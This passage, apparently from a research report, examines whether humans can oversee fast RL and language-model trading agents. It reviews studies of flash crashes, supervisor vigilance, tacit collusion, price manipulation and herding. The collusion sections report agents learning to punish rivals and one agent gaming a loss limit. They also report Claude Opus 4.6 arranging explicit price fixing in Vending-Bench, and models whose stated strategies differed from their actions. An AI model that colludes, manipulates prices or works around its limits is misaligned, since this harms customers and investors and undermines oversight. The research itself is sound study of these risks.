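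Attention can slip sooner when people have several things to do. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025), 123 participants across two experiments responded to certain targets while doing a tracking task in a driving simulator. Their performance declined within sessions of about 12 minutes, although the timing depended on the measure and on how quickly the targets appeared. The first experiment used psychology undergraduates, so trained operators might do better.

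People can find it harder to stay attentive when supervising a task than when doing it. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021) reports that people felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention when they supervised a self-driving car than when they drove. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, reported that vigilance also declined more when the car was automated.

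The decline in vigilance is one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). People may become worse at telling targets from other signals, become more reluctant to report targets, or stop looking. The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer display might help people recognize targets, but a supervisor who has become reluctant to raise the alarm may need assurance that nobody will punish false alarms.

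A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over evidence that it is wrong. A supervisor might see an odd trade and dismiss it because the agent is usually right. Pat DeLucia, a psychologist at Rice University, suggested that drivers may miss hazards because they get used to the car driving itself and become complacent (Rice University, 2019). The study did not isolate complacency as the cause, so these driving experiments are better evidence of failing attention than of misplaced trust. Either problem could get worse as agents improve, because supervisors get little practice at catching failures when an agent rarely fails.

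### Price moves that end before anyone can react

Some market events end before even an alert supervisor could respond. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in stock prices from 2006 to 2011, or about a dozen per trading day. They counted an event only if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds.

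Johnson and colleagues use timing to argue that machines drive these events. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least a second to notice a cue and physically react. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. This pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events, starting at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They interpret this as a transition to a market in which only machines set prices.

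Johnson and colleagues also built a model to explain why such a market would be unstable. Each trader chooses among strategies that respond to the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) meaningfully different strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they use little history. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 100 programs will often crowd into the same ones and move the price together. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and crowding is rare. The model reproduces the general pattern, but the evidence is indirect because the price data don't identify who traded. They acknowledged that choosing between explanations might require that information.

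*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) blames these crashes on market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. US rules protected the best price on each exchange but not orders at worse prices. A trader using an intermarket sweep order could meet the rule by sending orders to match the best prices on other exchanges, and then trade through the rest of one exchange's order book.

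Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.90 and 500 at $9.80, while exchange B has buyers for 100 at $10.00 and 1,000 at $9.99. A trader who wants to sell 800 shares quickly can send 100 to B and 700 to A. The price on A falls by 2%, even though B still has buyers for 1,000 shares at $9.99.

Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 crashes and spikes from four especially volatile months. They traced 67.85% to sweep orders and another 4.64% to exchanges' automatic routing of orders, which relies on the same gap in the rule. They could not classify the remaining 27.51%. In one case, shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds, and 57 of the 58 trades were sweep orders.

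Sweep orders can push prices in either direction, so Golub and colleagues' account is consistent with Johnson and colleagues' claim that spikes were about as common as crashes. Johnson and colleagues had used that claim to argue that a faulty rule about crashes could not be the whole explanation. The two explanations are also partly compatible, because Golub and colleagues speculate that high-frequency traders probably caused the crashes by using sweep orders, which ordinary investors cannot send.

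Using newer data, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) conclude in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* that the main cause is a simpler one, a brief shortage of liquidity, which a person's order can expose as easily as a program's. In their data, spreads tended to widen before an event, and the biggest price jumps often involved little trading. Henrichs and colleagues found 526 such events among 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The two totals are weak evidence of a trend, because a third of the 2021 events happened on a single day during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back.

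These studies show that prices can move too fast for people to intervene, but not that machines caused the moves, and they provide no evidence about reinforcement learning. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* points out that each event directly affects a single stock rather than the whole market, so the damage is usually limited. Supervisors may still have time to deal with the aftermath. Golub and colleagues found that the average spread across exchanges rose from 0.24% in the minute before an event to 0.58% in the minute after.

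### How fast intruders spread and defenders notice

In computer networks, the usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time between first getting in and moving to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. It describes the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

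The time between one criminal group breaking in and handing access to another also fell from hours to 22 seconds, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

Defenders are often much slower. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, rose to 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to a summary on daily.dev (2026). Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase to espionage groups and insiders who try to stay hidden for a long time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that organisations were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Dwell time ends at detection, so removing the intruder takes longer still.

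The 29 minutes and the 14 days are not directly comparable, because the first is an average for criminal attacks and the second is a median across a different company's investigations. Both companies also sell protection against the threats they measure. Still, the figures fit the distinction between bursts and slow accumulation. If an alert arrived promptly, a person on duty could approve a response within the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but probably not within 27 seconds. Against a patient spy, a faster response would help little unless someone first noticed the intrusion.

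Noticing is hard partly because there is so much to look at. CrowdStrike's threat hunters sift more than 14 million possible signs of an attack each day and send customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or about 100 a day, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). A filter that wrongly flagged one sign in 10,000 would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day, 14 for every real alert.

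Network activity can also come in fast bursts. CrowdStrike describes a campaign that hijacked access to language models and made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At that rate, a defender who needed 90 seconds to respond would have stopped it after about 150,000 requests.

These figures help explain why organisations want software that responds without waiting for approval. But they describe attackers, who can be this fast with ordinary scripts. They don't measure how quickly people would notice a learned defence agent isolating the wrong machines.

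### Setting limits in advance

For fast bursts of activity, people can largely avoid the need to react quickly by setting limits in advance and letting software enforce them. A simple program can check an agent's order rate, total position or losses far faster than a person can, and without lapses in attention.

Losses that build up slowly are harder to limit. A $10 cap on the loss from each trade does little about the fault that costs an average of 50 cents per trade. A $10,000 cap on total losses works better. It would stop that agent after about 20,000 trades on average, long before the 90,000 needed to identify the fault statistically. But a faultless agent that breaks even on average, with the same $50 standard deviation per trade, would also hit the cap by chance within 20,000 trades about 16% of the time. A higher cap would cause fewer false alarms but allow larger losses.

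A cap on losses also doesn't catch harm to others. If an agent makes money by manipulating prices, its accounts show a profit. An RL agent may even learn to work around a limit, because if it loses reward whenever it trips the limit, it has an incentive to stay just below it.

Rules set in advance can also have side effects. The rule protecting the best price on each exchange was meant to stop investors getting bad deals, but Golub and colleagues argue that its narrow scope helped cause thousands of sudden crashes.

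Even a well-chosen limit can leave people with difficult decisions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends several layers of automated checks, some that halt the agent and others that call in a person. It recommends stronger checks when the stakes are high or the agent's actions are hard to undo, and warns that badly calibrated monitors can overwhelm operators or miss serious failures. Stopping an agent can also do harm, for example when a halted trading agent leaves its firm with a large position in a falling market.

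Limits can also give people more time. Golub and colleagues describe a mechanism on the New York Stock Exchange that suspended automatic trading in a share after a large price move, typically between 1% and 5%. The exchange switched to a manual auction for between a fraction of a second and a minute or two, so that a designated market maker could find or supply more liquidity. A pause of that length may be enough to find buyers for a falling share, but an agent that makes one decision a day could have a costly bias for years before people could detect it from the agent's results.

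## Simulation experiments on collusion and price manipulation

An agent can make money at other people's expense through tacit collusion, which keeps profits above the competitive level without any agreement, or by pushing a price up and selling to people who buy as it rises. Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that real trading data don't identify which traders use which algorithms. Researchers have therefore mostly studied both problems by putting learning agents into simulated markets.

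### The discount factor at which collusion pays

The two traders in the discussion of Flo did better by holding back whenever the discount factor γ was above 1/2. The threshold depends on the profits at stake. If each agent earns C a round by cooperating, D once by defecting and P a round under punishment, cooperation holds when

C/(1−γ) ≥ D + γP/(1−γ), which gives γ ≥ (D−C)/(D−P).

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts earns 15 for one round, but its rival then retaliates and both earn 6 a round from then on. Keeping prices high is therefore the better choice only for a seller whose discount factor, the weight it gives each round relative to the one before, is above 5/9.

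However, a discount factor of 5/9 corresponds to a planning horizon of only 2.25 rounds. Most RL agents plan much further ahead.

The threshold rises if punishment is brief or slow to arrive. In this example, a single round of retaliation can't deter cheating, because the cheat gains 5 and loses only 4. Two rounds are enough if γ is at least 0.72. If the rival takes ten rounds to notice the undercutting and then punishes it forever, γ must be at least 0.94. Whether collusion is possible therefore depends as much on how visible cheating is as on how far ahead the agents plan. The calculation doesn't show that an agent that starts out knowing nothing would learn to punish.

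### Sellers that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provided the best-known evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to collude. In its simulations, Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program tried to maximise its own profit and could communicate only through its prices. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

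The retaliation helps distinguish collusion from other causes of high prices. Two sellers that had failed to learn that lower prices are more profitable would also charge too much, but neither would punish the other for undercutting. A seller lowering its price after a rival does is not enough to show retaliation, because a seller that maximizes only its immediate profit would also match part of the cut.

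Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, re-ran this pricing game with a stricter test. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. A rival maximising only its current profit would cut its price by 29% to 44% of the forced cut. The Q-learning rival cut its price by 130% of the forced cut, and the seller that had been forced to cut its price lost money. Without interference, the two sellers' profits were 86% of the way from the competitive level to the most they could earn as a cartel.

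### Collusion between traders

Traders compete differently from shops. If two speculators learn that an asset is worth 1 more than its current price, each wants to buy, but buying pushes the price up and reveals what they know. The standard model of this problem, published by the economist Albert Kyle in 1985, adds noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. A market maker sets the price from total orders and can't tell who is informed.

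In the simple version that Tran and Yu use, two competing speculators each buy 0.71 units. Their orders raise the price by 0.67, leaving a profit of 0.33 per unit, or about 0.24 per speculator. If they acted as a cartel, each would buy only 0.53 units, the price would rise by 0.50, and each would earn about 0.27. That is an eighth more profit, and the price would reflect only half of the news instead of two-thirds. One speculator could earn 0.30 by buying more while the other still bought 0.53 units, so by the same formula as before, collusion requires γ to be at least 0.53.

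In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learning speculators into a richer version of this market, with long-term investors who pay little attention to information about the asset's value. The speculators earned more than competitive profits without communicating, for reasons that depended on how much noise the market had.

Dou and colleagues found that the speculators used a price-trigger strategy only when noise was low and the market had many long-term investors. The speculators couldn't see each other's orders, but an unusually large price move suggested that someone had traded too aggressively. They learned to hold back because such a move led to a period of aggressive trading that reduced everyone's profits.

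When noise was high, the speculators could learn little from the price about who had cheated, but their profits were still above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a shared learning bias that they call over-pruning. Suppose an aggressive order earns 3 on average, with large swings, and a cautious order reliably earns 2. An agent that has estimated both correctly tries the aggressive order and happens to lose 17. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, the estimate falls from 3 to 1, and the agent switches to cautious orders. Because it experiments less as training goes on, it may never try the aggressive order often enough to correct the mistake. If the agent instead overrates an order, it keeps choosing that order, and the results correct the estimate. When both speculators come to underrate aggressive orders, they both trade cautiously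 and earn more.

At intermediate levels of noise, neither mechanism worked well and the outcome was not collusive. Goldstein calls the low-noise mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise one "artificial stupidity". Both mechanisms reduced liquidity and made prices less informative, which left other investors worse off.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and by the study's own account there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is partly a dispute about vocabulary, because economists have long used "tacit collusion" for strategies that punish competition without an agreement. But Brown's objection has some force in the high-noise case, where no agent punishes another. The distinction also matters in practice, because a better learning algorithm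 might fix an over-pruning agent but could make an agent that uses price triggers more effective.

Tran and Yu's experiments support the over-pruning account more strongly than the price-trigger account. At an ordinary level of noise, their Q-learning traders' aggressiveness was 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Yet when the researchers made one trader cheat, the other didn't react, and cheating was profitable. Traders with γ = 0, which ignore the future and so can't be deterred by punishment, traded even less aggressively than a cartel would. The collusive-looking result therefore didn't require any planning horizon. When Tran and Yu lowered the noise, the rival did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. Their market left out the long-term investors that Dou and colleagues found important, which may explain the difference in results.

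### Planners and trend followers

The speculators in that study learned from past outcomes without a model of what would happen next. In the follow-up *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2026) gave them explicit planning modules that predict how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The market also contained trend followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited resources.

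Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. If informed speculators buy heavily enough to push the price to $106, trend followers will see the rise and buy too. The speculators can sell to them near the top, and the price then falls back to $102. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

Several speculators will struggle to do this together. Once the price reaches $106, each wants to sell before the others, so the plan they shared while the price was rising is no longer in their individual interest. If one defects early and no large bubble forms, the others also have little opportunity to punish it. Even so, planning agents learned to create and exploit bubbles when trend following was strong. They coordinated through a more complicated set of price triggers, again without communicating. Goldstein reports that speculators using the simpler, reactive form of Q-learning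 did not produce this pattern.

This is some of the strongest evidence that looking ahead can make trading agents more harmful, and the behaviour resembles what Hall feared from his imaginary trader Flo. But the experiment compared agents with and without a planning method, so it doesn't show what happens when a designer changes only the discount factor. The result also depends on enough trend followers continuing to buy into bubbles. People who repeatedly lost money this way might stop, or learn to sell sooner.

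### How one trader can manipulate a price

A single trader can sometimes profit from moving a price even without trend followers. This requires a market where several small orders move the price more than one large order of the same total size. Suppose the price starts at 100, and a trade of q units moves it by √q and fills at the midpoint of the move. Buying four units one at a time raises the price to 104 and costs 408 in total. Selling all four in one order lowers the price to 102 and brings in 412, for a profit of 4.

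Suppose a trade of q units moves the price by √q and fills halfway between the old and new prices. Starting from a price of 100, an agent buys four units one at a time. Each purchase raises the price by 1, so the agent pays 100.5, 101.5, 102.5 and 103.5, or 408 in total, and the price reaches 104. It then sells all four units at once. The sale lowers the price by √4 = 2, so it fills at 103 and brings in 412, leaving the agent with a profit of 4 and no units. If a trade of q units moved the price by q instead, the sale would fill at 102 and bring in 408, for no profit. A trading fee of 0.5 per unit would also remove the profit, because it would total 4 on the eight units bought and sold.

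How far ahead the agent must plan depends on how its designers measure profit. If its reward is the cash it receives minus the cash it pays, it makes four large payments before it receives anything. With one trade per step, the scheme is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.996, which corresponds to a planning horizon of more than 250 steps. But many trading systems value their holdings at the current price after every step. The agent's rewards are then 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and finally −4. Even an agent that maximized only its next reward would start pushing the price up, because each purchase raises the recorded value of its existing holdings. Shortening the planning horizon would therefore prevent manipulation when the reward is based on cash, but could encourage the agent to push the price up when its holdings are revalued at every step.

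Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an RL agent could find this kind of strategy. In their simulated market, an order's lasting effect on the price grew very slowly with its size, in proportion to the size raised to the power 0.1. Each order also had a temporary cost. The agent traded over 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares. It observed only the time, the price and its current holding. After 500 training episodes, it bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last one.

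The researchers compared it with a conventional method that was given the form of the market's equations and estimated their parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. They also calculated a strategy using the true parameters. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test episodes, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

| Volatility per step | RL agent | Conventional, 500 orders | Conventional, 5,000 orders | True parameters known |
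| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |

At the middle level of volatility, the RL agent outperformed the conventional method even when that method had ten times as much data. The conventional method made expensive trades because of errors in its estimated parameters, while the agent didn't need to estimate them. But at the highest level of volatility, the agent's profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers considered this level realistic because they based it on daily price movements in Microsoft's shares.

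The claim that the agent discovered manipulation is also questionable. Its reward, as the researchers wrote it, added the value of the shares it bought instead of subtracting their cost. This rewarded the agent for buying at each step, whether or not the whole strategy made money. The rules then forced it to sell everything at the end, and in this market, buying gradually and selling in one block is manipulation. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign in the reward, the agent sold during the opening steps instead, which is the same scheme with buying and selling swapped.

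A useful control would train the same agent in a market where price moves are proportional to order size, so that manipulation loses money. If the agent still bought gradually and sold in a block, the cause would be the reward. Until someone runs that test, the study is better evidence that a badly specified reward can lead an agent to manipulate prices than that a profit-seeking agent will learn to do so.

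### Is it really collusion?

Two agents can earn high profits because each has learned badly, without colluding in the sense of enforcing an arrangement. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, looked for enforcement in a game where two traders must each sell 100 shares over ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both. If both sell ten shares per period, each gets about 1.3% less than its shares were originally worth. But each has a reason to sell sooner, before the other's sales push the price down, and if both do, both lose more.

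The researchers trained ten pairs of deep RL agents for 40,000 rounds of this game. Each agent had its own network and reward, and saw past prices and its own trades but not its opponent's trades. All ten pairs did better than the competitive benchmark, though worse than if they had sold steadily throughout. In the early periods, they sold less on average than competitive traders would.

To test for punishment, Koulouris and Campajola first trained a new agent against a fixed copy of this slow schedule, and it learned a way to earn more. They then returned to the original pairs and forced one agent to make the new agent's first trade. Its opponent responded to the effect on the price by selling slightly more than usual in periods 2 to 5, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still had shares to sell. In every pair, the deviating agent lost more from this response than it gained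 from deviating, whichever agent it was.

The researchers sampled thousands of selling schedules similar to the opponent's and found some that would have earned the opponent more while hurting the cheat less. Selling faster was therefore not just the opponent's most profitable reply, and it was more punitive than self-interest required at that point. This is better evidence of enforcement than high profits alone.

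The result is narrower than the reported 10,000 successful test cases suggest. The researchers set random price movements to almost zero, so test episodes for the same pair of agents were nearly identical, and only the ten training runs provide independent evidence. They also tested only one way of cheating. In a noisier market, an agent would find it harder to tell whether a price fell because a rival sold more or because of ordinary price movements. Dou and colleagues found that under those conditions, collusion came from learning bias rather than the threat of punishment.

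The training records are harder to interpret. Episodes resembling the tested deviation became more common until about episode 18,000 and then declined. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that the agents deviated less because punishment had started to work. But the researchers also reduced random experimentation over the first 30,000 episodes, which alone could have made unusual trades rarer.

### Market makers that competed

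Not every simulation produces collusion. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) used RL to train market-making agents. They trained one, agent A, in a market that a separate adversary made as difficult as possible, then fixed its policy and trained other agents against it.

Competition improved prices for other traders. Running alone in a stable market, agent A kept an average spread of 4.96. A profit-seeking rival that had trained against it averaged 4.19 under the same conditions, about 16% narrower. Another agent, rewarded only for reducing its opponent's profit, tightened spreads and took much of the business. A third, which could shift between seeking its own profit and harming agent A, gained a large market share while doing less damage to the others.

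The design made collusion unlikely. Agents could not see one another's quotes, and agent A could not adapt while its rivals were learning, so it could not learn to reward them for restraint. Most firms also would not want an agent whose only objective was to hurt a competitor, and that agent's success made the market more concentrated. The study shows that RL does not inevitably lead to collusion, and that agents' rewards and training partners strongly influence the outcome. It provides less evidence about what happens when two profit-seeking market makers keep adapting to each other.

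### What training taught language models

Tran and Yu studied training partners more directly, using RL to train small language models to set prices. Most of the models had 0.6 billion parameters, and the largest had 4 billion. Before training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model charged far more than even a monopolist would and ignored its rival. The researchers trained copies of it against different opponents, including another copy and a tit-for-tat player that matched the model's price from the previous round. A third opponent, the cheater, often undercut the model by 10% to 25% and stopped for ten rounds only if the model started a costly price war.

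After training, they paired each model with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10%. The table shows results from the first training run of each kind. On the price index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Trained against | γ | Price index with own copy | Share of a 10% cut that the rival matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own copy | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0% |
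| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 1.17 | 0% |
| Cheater | 0.9 | 1.16 | 100% |
| Own copy | 0 | 0.00 | 3% |
| Cheater | 0 | 0.05 | 3% |

Models that trained against tit-for-tat had learned to keep their prices high because undercutting provoked a response. They had never needed to punish undercutting themselves, so when two of them competed, either could have profited by undercutting the other. Models that trained against the cheater had learned to match price cuts. When two of those competed, they charged almost the same prices as the first pair, but a 10% cut lost money. Prices and profits alone would not have distinguished the two pairs.

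The comparison between discount factors is direct evidence that valuing later rewards can lead to higher prices. With the same model and the same cheating opponent, high prices appeared at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0. The same was true against tit-for-tat, where models with γ = 0 undercut until prices were competitive. But γ = 0.9 is a planning horizon of only ten rounds, and even with that horizon, a model trained against its own copy charged close to competitive prices. Whether a model learned to collude therefore depended on its training partner as well as its horizon.

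Enforcement was also unreliable, appearing in four of nine runs against the cheater (95% confidence interval 14% to 79%). Price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, because both models were charging slightly more than the monopoly price. In two of the nine runs, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed.

None of the language models learned by itself to start the price war that would have deterred the cheater, although this would have earned more than matching its cuts. RL can only reinforce actions an agent takes, and each of the nine models tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into a tenth of the responses during training, the model learned to start them in every run, though mostly in situations similar to those where they had been inserted. Q-learning programs, which try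 every available price, found the price war in only one of 50 runs with the same amount of experience as the language models, but in 49 of 50 with 30 times as much.

Larger models that had no special training in the game rarely enforced high prices either. Among the prompted pricing models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never carried them out. Testing an agent's behavior is therefore more reliable than reading its explanations.

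Some agents collude more openly. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which Andon Labs has language models run vending-machine businesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 contacted competing agents and arranged to fix prices. Unlike tacit collusion, this explicit agreement left messages that an overseer could find. Agents that agree to collude don't always enforce the agreement, however. When Tran and Yu let small language-model traders exchange messages, about four-fifths of the messages proposed acting together, but none threatened punishment, and no trader responded when another cheated.

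### From simulations to real markets

Q-learning programs typically need millions of rounds to learn to collude, and a common objection is that this takes too long. The objection is weakest in the fastest markets, because a trading program that acts every millisecond gets through a million rounds in about 17 minutes. However, experimenting in those markets costs real money, and conditions may change before an agent has finished learning.

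A firm could avoid those costs by training its agent in a simulator, as in most of these experiments. But once deployed, the agent would face rivals trained on different data and against different opponents. Koulouris and Campajola tested each agent with the partner it had trained alongside, which makes coordination easier. Tran and Yu's result suggests that problems are more likely when competing firms deploy copies of the same model, and that even then, whether they occur depends on how the developer trained the model.

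Another objection is that most of the experiments involve only two or three learning agents. In the simple trading model, the minimum discount factor for collusion among n speculators is

γ ≥ (n+1)² / (n² + 6n + 1).

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion through the threat of punishment is 0.53 for two speculators, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. Even 0.96 corresponds to a planning horizon of only about 27 steps, so the extra patience needed with many traders doesn't rule out collusion. Detection is the greater obstacle, because one cheat among a hundred traders has little effect on the price, and the others may be unable to distinguish that effect from noise. Over-pruning doesn't have this limitation, because each agent can make the same mistake without watching the others. Like herding, it needs no punishment.

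Results from these simulations may not carry over to real markets, which have order books, many related assets, changing rules and traders with different goals. An agent that learned to interpret price moves in a market with almost no noise might not detect cheating in a real one. More advanced learning methods may also behave differently from simple Q-learning. Tran and Yu cite research in which deep RL pricing agents settled closer to competitive prices. Goldstein argues that external validity, whether results also apply outside the experiment, is less of a concern for AI agents than for people because an algorithm has no awareness of being in an experiment, but this argument doesn't address the differences between simulated and real markets.

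*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents now place orders, some with real money, and that developers use RL to tune models directly on trading rewards. That doesn't mean these agents collude, but it makes the simulations more relevant to real markets than they were when Calvano and colleagues published theirs.

The best-supported objection, at least for trading, is that high profits come from failed learning. Tran and Yu found that cheating was profitable in their Q-learning markets, and that the supposed collusion disappeared when they let agents update their estimates for actions they hadn't taken. Customers and other investors lose money either way, so the explanation matters mainly for predicting what will happen as agents improve. Better learning algorithms should reduce profits that depend on over-pruning but could increase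 those that depend on punishment.

Telling collusion apart from other causes of high prices will be difficult in a real market. A regulator can't copy a stock exchange and force one trader in the copy to abandon a suspected collusive strategy. Tran and Yu suggest testing agents in a replica of their market, or comparing similar markets after one agent changes its behaviour. Data on prices alone, such as those from German fuel stations, can show that margins rose, but not how a seller would have responded if a rival had cut its price.

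## Simulation experiments on herding, runs and market stress

Unlike collusion, which profits the agents involved, selling at the same moment can hurt all the trading agents that do it. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could amplify volatility in times of stress if they all respond alike to similar prompts. Hall's imaginary trader Val illustrated the same danger, which requires neither an agreement between agents nor a long planning horizon.

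### How a small fall becomes a large one

Suppose 100 agents each sell 50 shares for every 1% fall in the price, and every 10,000 shares sold lower the price by 1%. A 1% fall triggers sales of 5,000 shares, which lower the price by a further 0.5%. That triggers sales of 2,500 shares and a fall of 0.25%. Each fall is half the size of the one before, so the total approaches 2% and the selling dies out.

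The feedback, k, is the size of each fall relative to the previous one. When k is below 1, the total fall is the initial shock divided by 1 − k. When k is 1 or more, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it. The table shows the total fall after an initial shock of 1%:

| Agents selling | k | After 5 falls | After 10 falls | After 20 falls | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
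| 100 | 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 180 | 0.9 | 4.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 220 | 1.1 | 6.1% | 15.9% | 57.3% | No limit |

How alike the agents are matters more than how many there are. If 60 of the 220 agents bought 50 shares for every 1% fall instead of selling them, k would drop from 1.1 to 0.5. k also depends on liquidity. If market makers withdrew and 5,000 shares were enough to move the price by 1%, even 100 sellers would bring k up to 1. If agents took 10 milliseconds to respond to each fall, 20 falls would take a fifth of a second, which is why exchanges use circuit breakers to interrupt the loop.

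### Learning to follow the herd

Regulators may not be able to detect this kind of feedback from the figures they usually watch. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, models a market in which each price change is random news plus a push from traders responding to the previous change. When the push equals one standard deviation of the news and traders follow the trend, the chance that one fall follows another is 84%, and runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average. If traders instead bet against the trend with a push of the same size, the chance is 16% and the average run lasts 1.2 periods. Yet the two markets have the same volatility, trading volume and frequency of large losses.

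A regulator could tell them apart by counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. When the push is a tenth as strong as the news, the regulator needs about 2,700 observations to identify its direction with 95% confidence. Collecting them takes 45 minutes at one observation a second, but more than ten years with daily prices.

Aldridge then added agents that learned by RL whether to trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. Trading against the herd always lost money, because the model has no outside price to pull the market back. Trading with the herd was more profitable when more agents did it. When 15% of the agents started out following the herd, almost all the agents learned to stay out, but when 40% did, 98% ended up following it. The average run of falling prices then lasted 3.6 periods, compared with 2.6 without the learning agents.

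Market makers, who earned a spread for absorbing the herd's orders, shortened these runs. But they all withdrew at once when the agents following the herd had too much capital (0.51 in the model's units), and returned only after that capital fell below 0.21. Each trade lasted a single period, so this behavior did not require planning far ahead.

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment that used real prices. The researchers trained deep RL agents on hourly data for the cryptocurrencies AAVE, Ethereum Classic and SUI. Each agent could invest none, half or all of its money. The basic reward was the agent's return after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, with a penalty for being invested during a crash. The researchers adjusted this reward to create three types of trader. They counted an hour as stressed if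 the agent lost more than 2%.

| Agent | Change to the basic reward | Frequency of stress | Length of stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational arbitrageur | Extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading | Moderate | In between |
| Manipulator | Bonus for frequent trading, with a short planning horizon | Lowest | Longest |
| Herd-follower | Bonus for investing more after rises and less after falls | Highest | Shortest |

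These rankings are rough. The researchers judged episode length by eye from charts, using one training run per configuration and about ten weeks of test prices for each currency. Two of the rational agents learned never to invest. The manipulator's long episodes are also weak evidence about the effect of planning horizons, because the researchers changed its reward and horizon together.

A bigger limitation is that each agent traded alone, at past prices that its orders could not move. The experiment therefore measured the agents' own losses but not their effect on the market, which can be sharply different. Aldridge proves that a herd-follower that reacts to the latest price change and adjusts its holdings in half steps can never be stressed for more than two periods in a row, because it sells out of its position. Those sales prolong the fall for everyone else. In the actual price data,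 returns in consecutive hours were almost unrelated, so there was no sign of net herding at that timescale.

### A run on a fund

In a run on an investment fund, each withdrawal hurts the investors who stay, which gives them a reason to leave too. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom were AI agents that could withdraw. An agent that redeems its share gets 1 immediately. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so if W others redeem, an agent that stays gets

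2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do. Each agent should therefore stay if it expects the others to stay, and redeem if it expects them to redeem. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better below θ = 0.5 and staying is better above about 0.77.

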